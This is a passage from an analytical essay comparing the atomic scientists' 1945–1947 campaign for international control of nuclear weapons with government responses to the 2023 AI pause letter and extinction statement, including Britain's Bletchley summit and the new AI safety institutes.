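Worried publics do not always produce cooperative governments, as the United States has shown since 2025. But eight countries are far too few to rule out a tendency. With eight cases, the correlation between public mood and policy would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and few relationships in politics are that strong. The eight are not fully independent either, since France and Germany take part in the convention through the same EU decision.

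The surveys are also less reliable in poorer countries. Stanford HAI warns that online surveys there can include too many young, urban and educated people, and that this was a particular problem in KPMG and Melbourne's Nigerian sample. Suppose that educated city dwellers make up 30 per cent of a country's population, and that 80 per cent of them are optimistic about AI, compared with 50 per cent of everyone else. If they make up 90 per cent of the sample, the survey will report that 77 per cent of the country is optimistic, when the true figure is 59 per cent.

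The Melbourne researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education. These controls help, but like the weighting in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, they can't make up for the missing views of people who never answer online surveys. The results on AI use also suggest that the sample may be unrepresentative. Employees in emerging economies reported using AI at work more than employees in rich countries did, whereas data covering whole populations show that people use AI more in richer countries. Part of this contrast arises because the survey covered only people with jobs. The rest probably reflects who answered, which could also affect the figures on trust because they come from the same people.

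## The atomic scientists and international control, 1945–1947

Between 1944 and 1947, many of the physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb tried to get governments to put it under international control. This is probably the closest precedent for the warnings about AI, since the people giving the warnings had built the technology themselves and wanted rival countries to manage it together. Historians have also had decades to study the American records, so they can often tell who changed an official's mind and who merely agreed with him. The scientists won their fight over American law but did not get an international agreement.

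### Warnings in secret

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. He urged both men to tell the Soviet Union, then their ally, about the bomb and to start negotiating before an arms race began. In a memo for Roosevelt he called for a complete exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but he didn't explain how to check that countries kept their promises. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bohr left the meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impact, when he had mostly given the president the idea that he might be a security risk. Churchill reacted even worse, suggesting that Bohr "ought to be confined" (quoted in *Once More Into the Breach*, Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021).

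Insiders were no more persuasive at first. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, and his colleague James Conant told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. They proposed sharing the basic science and letting an international body carry out inspections. In June 1945 a group at the University of Chicago led by James Franck urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan, or at least to first consult its allies, including the Soviet Union. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki two months later.

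Bohr spoke privately with both Roosevelt and Churchill, access that few campaigners get, but achieved nothing. Secrecy made it hard to try again, because the scientists couldn't recruit allies in Congress or the press. It also gave a large advantage to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the programme to build the bomb. From late 1945 Groves usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Several scientists thought it would take only a few, but Groves could dismiss his critics as uninformed because his own rules kept the facts from them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

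The scientists were therefore right on the question they knew most about, but many officials still believed Groves. Officials who hear two experts disagree can't easily tell which one knows more, and may well trust the one with access to more secrets.

### Three claims and a new organisation

After Hiroshima, the War Department asked the scientists to show restraint in speaking publicly, and for two months they mostly did. Drueding's *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004) dates the end of their silence to 3 October 1945, when the May-Johnson bill on the control of atomic energy appeared. By 31 October, people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation's *Our History* puts its membership at nearly 2,500 by 1948.

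Most of the activists were young and unknown. Only six of the 23 delegates at the Washington office in November 1945 were 35 or older. The famous laboratory leaders who already advised the government, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Conant, stayed out of the movement.

Garisto (2021), in *December 1945*, quotes the movement's slogan: "NO SECRET; NO DEFENSE; WORLD CONTROL!" It condensed an argument with three steps:

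- *No secret.* The basic science was already public, so other countries would build a bomb however much the United States concealed.
- *No defence.* Once they had it, nothing could reliably protect American cities.
- *World control.* Countries could therefore be safe only if they controlled atomic energy together.

Physicists could speak with authority on the first step and with some authority on the second. The third was a political judgement on which a diplomat might know as much as they did. It was also what the scientists were asking for, and they agreed about it least, which was awkward for the movement. Some wanted a United Nations agency to control atomic energy, while others, such as the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Harold Urey, thought that only a world government would be enough.

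### The victory at home

The May-Johnson bill would have given a commission of military and civilian experts control of all forms of atomic energy, and people who broke its secrecy rules could have gone to prison. President Harry Truman wanted Congress to pass it quickly. The movement opposed the bill, but the most senior experts at first supported or accepted it. Groves, Bush and Conant testified in favour, and Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence found it acceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

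The House Military Affairs Committee planned one day of hearings on the bill, 9 October. Scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge protested, and the committee added a second day on 18 October, when Szilard, one of the Chicago physicists, testified against the bill. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that the committee, "flooded with scientists' protests", began overhauling the bill. By the end of October the four main laboratories had agreed to send people to meet senators three times a week. Unions, farmers and women's organisations joined the scientists. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November.

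On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge of atomic energy. The Senate passed it on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August. The scientists didn't get everything they wanted. After newspapers reported on Soviet atomic spies in February 1946, Congress changed the secrecy provisions, and it also added a committee through which the army and navy could advise the new civilian commission.

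Congress might have done this anyway, since many Americans disliked military control in peacetime and some legislators had their own doubts about the bill. But the timing fits the scientists' claim, because Truman pressed for a quick vote until they began to protest, then abandoned the bill within two months. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* also describes an analysis that John Snyder, one of Truman's officials, gave the president before he changed his mind. Snyder listed the bill's faults and argued that a good law should rest on scientific expertise. He might have objected without the lobbying, but this is still better evidence than most campaigns have. The scientists probably did change the law, and they almost certainly stopped Congress from rushing the first bill through.

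This fight was easier than the next one for three reasons. Congress could settle the matter without Soviet agreement. The scientists were trying to stop a particular bill, which a small group can sometimes do by causing delay. They also had a personal stake, because the bill threatened their freedom to work and to talk to their colleagues.

The scientists' successful campaign for civilian control at home hindered the effort for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe quote the historian Barton Bernstein, who found that in 1946 American scientists put far more effort into the domestic campaign than into analysing plans for international control. The domestic fight also divided politicians, and conservatives who backed the military on the domestic bill tended to side with it against international control too. The two debates might have been less partisan if they hadn't happened at the same time.

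### How Oppenheimer's report became Baruch's plan

The idea of international control moved quickly from private memos to official policy. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada issued a joint declaration calling for it. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946, less than six months after Hiroshima. The idea had reached the first three levels of the outcome ladder (the agenda, official wording and a new institution), but it never reached the fourth, a binding commitment.

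Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare American policy for the commission to discuss, partly to keep atomic diplomacy in his own department. David Lilienthal, a former head of a large public power company, led the committee's consultants. One of them, Oppenheimer, taught the others how atomic energy worked and then wrote much of the report. The scientists' influence over the text was greatest at this point, and they owed some of it to a struggle between officials that had little to do with the danger of the bomb.

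The consultants believed that inspectors alone could not catch a country that wanted to cheat. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, a UN body that would own every uranium mine and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. Any national plant of that kind would then be a violation in itself, so inspectors wouldn't have to work out what its owners intended. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that, if the system broke down and governments seized whatever was on their soil, no country would start with an overwhelming lead. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end of a series of stages.

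Oppenheimer, the plan's most eminent physicist, also suggested its most important technical shortcut, "denaturing" reactor fuel. Mixing in another form of the same element would let the fuel run a power station but not explode. If this had worked, countries could safely have run their own reactors. The report said that a country with enough skill might remove the added material, and soon after publication other scientists (and Groves) correctly called the idea impractical.

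In March 1946, the month the report came out, Truman appointed Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the UN commission, with the power to shape policy. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. His advisers were friends and associates he had chosen, who knew little about atomic energy. The plan he presented on 14 June kept the idea of an international authority but changed much of the rest. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a very different proposal.

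| Issue | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining and refining | Owned by the international authority | Left largely to private industry | Outside the plan, which focused on banning weapons |
| American bombs | Handed over at the end of several stages | Also given up late, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
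| Violations | Plants spread across countries to limit the gain from cheating | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly atomic attack | Penalties under each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not abolished | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

The scientists were unhappy about Baruch's appointment but had no effective response. They had influenced the report through one member of one committee, and they lost most of that influence when Truman chose Baruch. A better relationship with Truman might have helped Oppenheimer's case, but at a meeting in October 1945 he told the president that he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman afterwards called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policymaking. Haas's point about experts with government posts needs qualifying here, because an expert in a temporary post can influence a draft but somebody else can still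 rewrite it.

At the end of December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan couldn't control Soviet atomic energy without Soviet agreement, so the Soviet abstention amounted to a veto. The talks continued, but according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948 and the discussions stopped in November 1949, a few months after the Soviet atomic test.

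### What Americans knew and wanted

The best evidence on public opinion comes from a Cornell University study based on interviews with Americans in June and August 1946, before and after the navy tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. Eberhart (1947) summarised the results in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. About 98 per cent of adults had heard of the bomb, but a third couldn't say what the United Nations was for, even in terms as general as working for peace, including a fifth of those who said they had voted in 1944. These people could hardly have had a view on whether the UN should control the bomb.

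By then the scientists had been making speeches and writing articles for most of a year. Americans accepted their first claim, were divided on the second and rejected the third.

| The scientists' claim | What Americans thought in summer 1946 |
|---|---|
| No secret | Only 7 per cent thought other countries would never build a bomb or would need ten years or more; at least a quarter had no idea |
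| No defence | A quarter agreed; well over a third thought the United States would develop a defence before others had the bomb; a third had no opinion |
| World control | A large majority of those who knew of the UN opposed giving it control |

Most opponents of UN control thought it meant giving the secret away to foreigners. Yet most of them had just told the interviewer that other countries would soon build their own bomb. Earlier polls had found the same contradiction. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans didn't want to share the secret, and about 90 per cent thought the country couldn't keep it for long, so at least about 60 per cent must have held both views. The scientists had assumed that people who accepted their premises would also accept international control.

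Wording affected poll results as much then as it does in polls about AI. In October 1945 only 17 per cent of respondents wanted to put the making of atomic bombs under the UN Security Council, but 67 per cent wanted the major countries to agree never to use them in war. Support was much higher for the promise than for the institution that might have enforced it. In the Cornell study, too, respondents who knew of the UN wanted it to have the power to settle disputes between the United States and other countries, but they opposed letting it control the atomic bomb.

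A year after atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, half the respondents said they were not at all worried about the bomb, and only a quarter said they were worried. Only one in seven of the unworried, or about 7 per cent of the public, gave a reason for thinking the bomb would not harm them, such as expecting a defence against it. The rest mostly felt that they couldn't do anything about it, had too much else to do, or could leave it to the government. One man said he earned a dollar a bushel picking apples and didn't see why he should worry. Others thought the bomb was so powerful that no government would dare to start a war.

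Eberhart concluded that repeating the facts wouldn't necessarily make people more concerned, because they could accept a fact without changing how they thought about anything else. She expected a threatening incident to produce a strong reaction. The spy stories of February 1946 had already caused one, but they made people want more secrecy and less cooperation.

These findings reverse the usual gap between public opinion and policy. In June 1946 the American government formally proposed more international control than most of the public wanted, so majority opinion can't have been the reason for the proposal. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that domestic pressure led Truman to commit to the principle of international control in late 1945, before getting anything from Moscow in return. This could still be true if the pressure came from organised groups and newspapers, or from people who wanted some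 sort of agreement and hadn't thought about the details. Public opinion may have helped put international control on the agenda, but it doesn't explain what the government proposed.

### The advertising campaign

The scientists believed that ordinary people who understood the bomb would make their leaders control it. On 14 February 1946 William Higinbotham, the Federation's chairman, asked the War Advertising Council, which produced public service advertising, for a national campaign. According to Melillo's *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans*, announcers on popular radio programmes, including Bob Hope's, began reading messages about atomic energy in late summer. One told listeners that ignorance was a keg of dynamite and that they were sitting on it. The messages urged listeners to read newspapers and form discussion groups.

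Albert Einstein chaired the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which tried to raise $1 million for public education. It paid for leaflets and lectures and supported some early documentary films, but it couldn't raise enough money to extend the campaign from radio to print. Its members were unhappy when they met in July 1947. TIME's *Atomic Age* (1947) reported that Urey saw no progress at the UN and expected none. The committee called for a world government, which was even less likely than the agreement on international control it had failed to get. It disbanded in 1951.

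Melillo blames the campaign's failure on disagreements among the scientists, a lack of money, and messages that frightened people without telling them what to do. This fits the Cornell results, since many people already felt helpless. She also argues that the scientists' failure to back the campaign fully "partly opened the door to an arms race", but the dates count against this. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had given up whatever hope it had in the negotiations by mid-1946, and the first radio messages went out after that. Einstein signed a fundraising letter on 11 December 1946, less than three weeks before the commission voted. A better campaign might have changed some opinions, but it would have had to start much earlier to change the policy.

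### Could any plan have succeeded?

Critics at the time blamed Baruch, especially for insisting that the Soviet Union give up its veto. Walter Lippmann and Dean Acheson thought the veto mattered much less than Baruch believed, because the other countries could respond to a violation of the treaty however they liked, even with war, whatever the Security Council decided. Baruch had told Americans that the issue was vital, which made it hard for him to back down. Wu also faults the American side for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed.

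If the veto was unimportant, however, giving way on it wouldn't have saved the talks. The two governments also disagreed about who should take the first risk, and each wanted the other to trust it at the moment when cheating would gain the most. Under Baruch's plan the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium and facilities while the United States kept its bombs. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace compared this to asking a card player to show his only two cards before the other side decides whether to keep playing. Under Gromyko's plan the United States would destroy its bombs before anybody could be confident that the Soviet Union wasn't building its own.

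Inspection created a similar problem, because inspectors with enough access to find a secret bomb programme would also learn where to bomb it, and some American generals and intellectuals were openly discussing a preventive war. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors, who would have threatened his closed political system even if nobody attacked.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" and think that better policymaking would probably not have helped. They suggest that much larger changes might have helped, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept second place, or roughly equal military strength between the United States and the Soviet Union. One historian they cite speculates that Soviet policy might have been more accommodating if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945.

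There is less evidence about Stalin than about Truman, because historians have had less access to Soviet records. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, but a diplomat defending his old government had reason to present the failure of the talks as inevitable. Still, Stalin committed fully to the project after August 1945, and nothing he did afterwards suggests he would have given it up in a deal. The Americans weren't eager for a deal either. Baruch preferred no agreement to a weaker one, partly because he and his advisers expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades.

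The best chance for international control, if there was one, probably came before Hiroshima, when Bohr was arguing for telling the Soviet Union about the bomb. The scientists' public movement began only after that. Even in Bohr's time the chance may have been small, because the Soviet Union already had spies in the Manhattan Project and was unlikely to be reassured by hearing what it partly knew.

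### Lessons for experts and the public

Zaidi and Dafoe draw more hopeful lessons than the outcome suggests. Governments seriously considered a plan that would have seemed absurd a few years earlier, because the bomb was shocking and the war had discredited ordinary diplomacy. Experts had real power over the plan's drafts. Zaidi and Dafoe advise experts to spend time learning politics and finding allies, which they think may do more good than a little extra research. They also advise campaigners to work with "realists", officials who care mainly about national power. Realists can make a proposal respectable, though in 1946 they abandoned the plan as soon as it required concessions.

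Their view of the public is more cautious. Politicians watched opinion closely, and Baruch worried about even small changes in support for his plan. But officials could also shape that opinion. Groves may have been the source of the spy stories that strengthened the case for military control, although historians aren't sure. Public attention therefore gave the scientists influence without giving them much control over how people would use it. (Scientists had more success in some later campaigns, such as the one against nuclear tests in the atmosphere.)

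### Where the comparison with AI fails

The American government owned the bombs and the plants that made them. If Truman and Congress had wanted to hand them over, no company could have stopped them by threatening to move abroad. Private firms build most frontier AI, so an agreement between governments would also have to bind businesses with a lot of money at stake. Jacobs and Page's findings suggest that officials would listen to those businesses. Even in 1946, when nuclear power hardly existed as an industry, Baruch changed the plan to favour private business.

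AI is already useful to millions of people, while the economic value of atomic energy was still a guess in the 1940s. Governments would find it harder to separate safe uses from dangerous ones than with atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe also expect cheating to be harder to detect with AI than with nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and large plants. If both sides found inspection too intrusive when they only had to track uranium, it could be a serious obstacle for AI too.

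Atomic scientists didn't have to persuade the public that the danger was real, because people had read about Hiroshima. AI scientists have no comparable example, and some of them hope that a serious accident would finally make the public take the danger seriously. In the Cornell study, half of Americans were not worried at all a year after Hiroshima, which gives little reason for that hope.

In 1946 only the United States had atomic weapons, so any agreement required it to give up something the Soviet Union didn't have. The United States and China now both build frontier AI models, which should make it easier to find terms that require similar concessions from both.

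## How governments responded to the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement

In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful models for six months. In May, hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. No government adopted the pause. But within months, several leaders quoted or echoed the extinction statement, 28 governments signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States founded institutes to test advanced models.

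Britain is the best place to check whether the warnings caused any of this, because its government published dated documents at nearly every step.

### The letter and the statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. If the companies couldn't arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also asked for longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated content, outside audits and liability for harm.

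The pause letter's limit, "more powerful than GPT-4", was vague. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure of power. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That would reassure a government worried about China only if it believed the pause would end after six months.

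By August 2026 the letter had 31,810 signatures. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories first saw it when they were asked to sign. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Some early signatures were fake, but the institute says the prominent names now at the top of the list are genuine.

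Those three company heads, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, did sign the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists as signatories Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, and professors from Chinese universities. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The statement said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war.

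The extinction statement was deliberately short. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a long letter. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the organisers' stated aim was to make it easier for experts to voice concerns about the worst risks. That goal is at the lowest level of the outcome ladder. A minister could endorse the statement without spending money or annoying companies, whereas endorsing the pause would have meant telling OpenAI to stop work.

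### Warnings from the people building AI

Critics of the statement asked why people who thought their product might kill everyone were still making it. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, objected to hearing about the risk from people who had "poured billions of dollars into these companies". A company that calls its technology dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. If governments respond by requiring expensive licences, large companies can afford them more easily than small competitors.

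This criticism fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter. The statement committed its signatories to nothing, while a pause would have stopped the leading companies from training their next models. But a pause could have helped their competitors. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier in the month he signed the letter.

Company interests can't explain all the signatures. Hinton had just left Google to speak more freely, and many of the other signatories were academics, so an official who ignored the company heads would still have to decide how to treat the academics' warnings.

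Critics also commonly objected that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information. Human Rights Watch and other organisations wanted scientists to concentrate on known risks. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, replied that societies can manage several risks at once. The Future of Life Institute made the same point about its letter, and added that it had supported the EU's AI law and other measures against present harms.

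Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that the public can worry about both AI's extinction risk and its current harms. Ministers may find it harder to address both at a summit, where time is limited. The British government focused the Bletchley summit on frontier AI, and more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained in an open letter that it had left out the people AI was already affecting. The critics had a reasonable case about the summit's agenda. But President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days before the summit opened, covered discrimination, privacy and workers as well as dangerous models.

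### Britain before the extinction statement

A week after the date on the pause letter, the British government published a policy paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Under its plan, existing regulators would apply five broad principles, and the government did not intend to introduce new legislation at first. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, warned that legislating too early could place "undue burdens on businesses".

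The same paper included a plan for a central unit to monitor unlikely but very serious risks, such as existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any task). Officials could hardly have added this in response to the letter, because the paper took months of work and consultation. At least some of them were therefore already thinking about existential risk, even if it had little effect on the policy.

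Donelan also announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. She said its purpose was to ensure that "the UK builds its capability", and did not mention safety when describing it (Donelan, 2023, *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*).

By late May the emphasis had changed. On 24 May Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. Their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), listed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The taskforce now had £100 million and was to develop approaches to AI safety that would inform international ones. Sunak argued that AI safety would increasingly require international work and that Britain was "well placed to lead" the discussion.

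The Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement six days later. Sunak shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was looking at the matter "very carefully". According to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he told broadcasters that this was why he had met the company heads the week before, and that he had already raised AI with other G7 leaders in Japan. The earlier joint statement supports his account.

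British AI regulation had not changed by the day after the extinction statement, when Hayward (2023) described the government's approach as "keenly light touch" in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*.

### The summit announcement

On 7 June the UK government announced that it would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. Its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), cited the experts' warning of the previous week, then the meeting with company heads, the G7 talks and a planned briefing of the UN Security Council. The same day, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* (2023) that claims about existential risk seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action.

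Sunak was careful about how far he endorsed those claims. Five days later, at London Tech Week with Hassabis, somebody asked him whether he thought AI posed an existential risk. According to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*, he talked about jobs and misuse, then mentioned risks that "some would call existential".

Sunak went further in a speech on 26 October, a week before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he quoted the whole extinction statement and argued that leaders had to take the risks seriously when so many of the biggest developers were warning about them. He therefore treated the signatories' commercial position as a reason to believe them. He also told people not to lose sleep over the danger, acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen, and announced an AI Safety Institute. LBC's *Sunak to address benefits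 and possible existential threat in speech on AI* (2023) reported that a Government Office for Science paper released with the speech found too little evidence to rule out a threat to humanity.

### What explains the change in British policy?

The extinction statement can't have prompted the government to start talking about existential risk, because officials had already done so in March and Sunak on 24 May. That explanation fails what Collier calls a hoop test, which rules it out.

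The narrower claim that the statement led to the summit could still be true, since the summit was announced eight days later. But governments rarely plan a world summit in eight days, and Sunak wanted President Biden's support for this one. British officials had probably discussed some kind of international meeting before 30 May, although no published document proves it. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament had already responded to the pause letter by asking Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a global summit on AI. The letter may therefore have contributed indirectly to the British summit, though there is no evidence that Sunak got the idea from the parliamentarians. The government's references to the experts' warning are only weak evidence that the statement led to the summit.

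Private access fits the dates better. The joint statement shows that Sunak and the three company heads discussed existential threats, and a record from the same day shows the taskforce's new emphasis on safety. Hassabis also briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). But the private and public warnings are hard to separate, because all three company heads signed the extinction statement. The organisers had to collect and verify signatures before releasing it, so the three may already have agreed to sign when they met Sunak.

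Some people who had issued warnings also took government posts, which is the kind of influence Haas described. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay in the *Financial Times* in April 2023 that argued for slowing the race to build what he called "God-like AI". In June he became chair of the taskforce that later turned into the AI Safety Institute.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 helps explain why governments acted in 2023 rather than 2021. It can't explain the change between March and June, because Donelan's department finished its light-touch policy paper months after ChatGPT came out. It also can't explain why Britain, rather than another country, organised the summit, since every other government had seen the same product.

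Sunak's wish for a British role is a much better explanation. Britain had left the EU and, Hayward reported, had failed to persuade the White House to set up a joint technology council like the EU's. In the summit announcement, officials said that Brexit let Britain act quickly, that its AI industry ranked third in the world, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had just opened offices in London. O'Malley (2023), in *What did the Bletchley AI summit actually achieve?*, described the event as an attempt to make Britain a major player in AI and to secure Sunak a political legacy.

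But in the March policy paper, ministers already wanted Britain to lead the international conversation on AI by showing other countries the benefits of light regulation. By June they wanted it to lead on safety. The warnings best explain this change, and the private ones probably mattered more than the public statement because they came first. Safety was also a convenient choice, since the EU was well ahead on legislation and the United States had most of the companies.

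Voters don't seem to have had much influence on how governments responded. Gill concluded in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that Sunak could claim some success but that voters were unlikely to notice.

The most plausible account is therefore that Sunak wanted an international role, and company heads and scientists persuaded him that safety was the right subject. On this account, the extinction statement made the summit easier to justify and may have brought the announcement forward. If a cabinet paper from early May proposing a safety summit were found, it would rule out the statement as the original cause.

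The warnings apparently had no effect on British law. In October Sunak still said his answer was "not to rush to regulate", essentially what Donelan had written in March. The Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank, warned that keeping this approach at home could leave Britain with little influence if the United States and the EU agreed on stricter rules.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley

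Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, the first day of the summit, according to The Week's *When Rishi met Elon*. They recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and resolved to work together on the risks. The signatories included the United States and China. Sunak had defended inviting China, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

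The declaration changed only official wording, because it required nobody to change a law or stop a project. It still matters that the United States and China signed the same description of the danger, though they could do so partly because it didn't oblige either of them to act.

On the second day of the summit, Sunak announced that "like-minded governments", which did not include China's, would be able to test new models from eight companies before release. This was closer to practical cooperation, but the companies' participation was voluntary. Perrigo (2023) reported in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* that few details were available. Governments also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety.

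The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* judged the summit a very good idea and, overall, very well executed, though it called Sunak's choice to interview Musk in public a "silly decision". It put particular weight on political and industry leaders having met at all to discuss how to manage the risks. On the outcome ladder, that is mainly a success in setting the agenda.

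### Other governments

The dates rule out some claims about the two warnings, though they can't confirm any.

| Response | Date in 2023 | Type of outcome | Which warning came early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British policy paper mentions existential risk | 29 March | Official wording | Neither, in practice |
| G7 leaders start talks on generative AI | 20 May | Agenda | Pause letter |
| Sunak and company heads mention existential threats | 24 May | Official wording | Pause letter |
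| Britain announces the summit | 7 June | Agenda | Both |
| Seven American companies make safety promises | 21 July | Voluntary promises by companies | Both |
| Von der Leyen quotes the extinction statement | 13 September | Official wording | Both |
| Britain announces its AI Safety Institute | 26 October | New institution | Both |
| Biden signs an executive order on AI | 30 October | Domestic rules | Both |
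| Governments sign the Bletchley Declaration | 1 November | Official wording | Both |

In the United States, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May, before the extinction statement. When reporters asked about the statement, the White House press secretary gave a general answer about reducing risks in order to seize opportunities. In July seven companies promised to let outsiders test their models and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Biden's executive order went further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, which was probably more than any existing model had used.

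President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI bound companies, so it was stronger than anything agreed at the Bletchley summit. It created no US obligations to other countries, and a later president could cancel it without Congress. The administration was already working on AI policy before ChatGPT was released. The warnings may have drawn its attention to extreme risks, but the public documents don't show how much.

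Von der Leyen made the most prominent official use of the extinction statement when she quoted it in her annual State of the Union speech to the European Parliament. In the same speech, she proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. The statement clearly influenced the speech, but it had much less influence on the EU's AI law, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021.

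The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, has claimed a larger effect. Its press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credited the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk, and noted that the EU had since strengthened its draft law and that Congress had held hearings. These events also followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they may not have resulted from the letter. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, was gloomier in the same press release, complaining of too much talk, too many photo opportunities and no new laws.

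G7 leaders agreed to start the Hiroshima process, a set of talks on generative AI, ten days before the extinction statement. On 30 October they published a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. The statement therefore can't have prompted the talks, though it might have affected the code.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters in June that the world had to take the scientists' warnings seriously. In July, Britain convened the Security Council's first meeting on AI while holding the council's rotating presidency. That meeting is poor evidence of a separate UN response, because Sunak's government had planned it as part of the same diplomatic effort. In October, Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI, but the UN had already proposed one in 2020.

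Timing also makes it hard to credit the warnings with China's early moves. Chinese regulators published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April, less than three weeks after the date on the pause letter. A national security commission chaired by Xi Jinping called for better management of AI security on 30 May, the same day as the extinction statement, so it can hardly have been responding to the statement. Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative in October, two weeks before a Chinese vice minister attended the Bletchley summit. Chinese scientists may have warned their own government privately, as Western scientists warned theirs, but much less of the Chinese record is public.

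### Smaller requests and safety institutes

Several of the pause letter's other requests had more success than the pause. Biden's order allowed the American government to track the largest training runs, the companies promised to work on watermarks, and the Bletchley agreement provided for some testing by outsiders. These measures may not have resulted from the letter, because specialists had proposed similar ones for years. The letter drew on their ideas, and governments could have done the same without it. The measures still left companies free to train more powerful models.

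The safety institutes were the most durable result. During the week of the summit, Harris announced an American institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency that develops technical standards. Leaders at the 2024 Seoul summit agreed to link such institutes in an international network (UK government, *AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). In 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, saw the government turning away from safety at the time.

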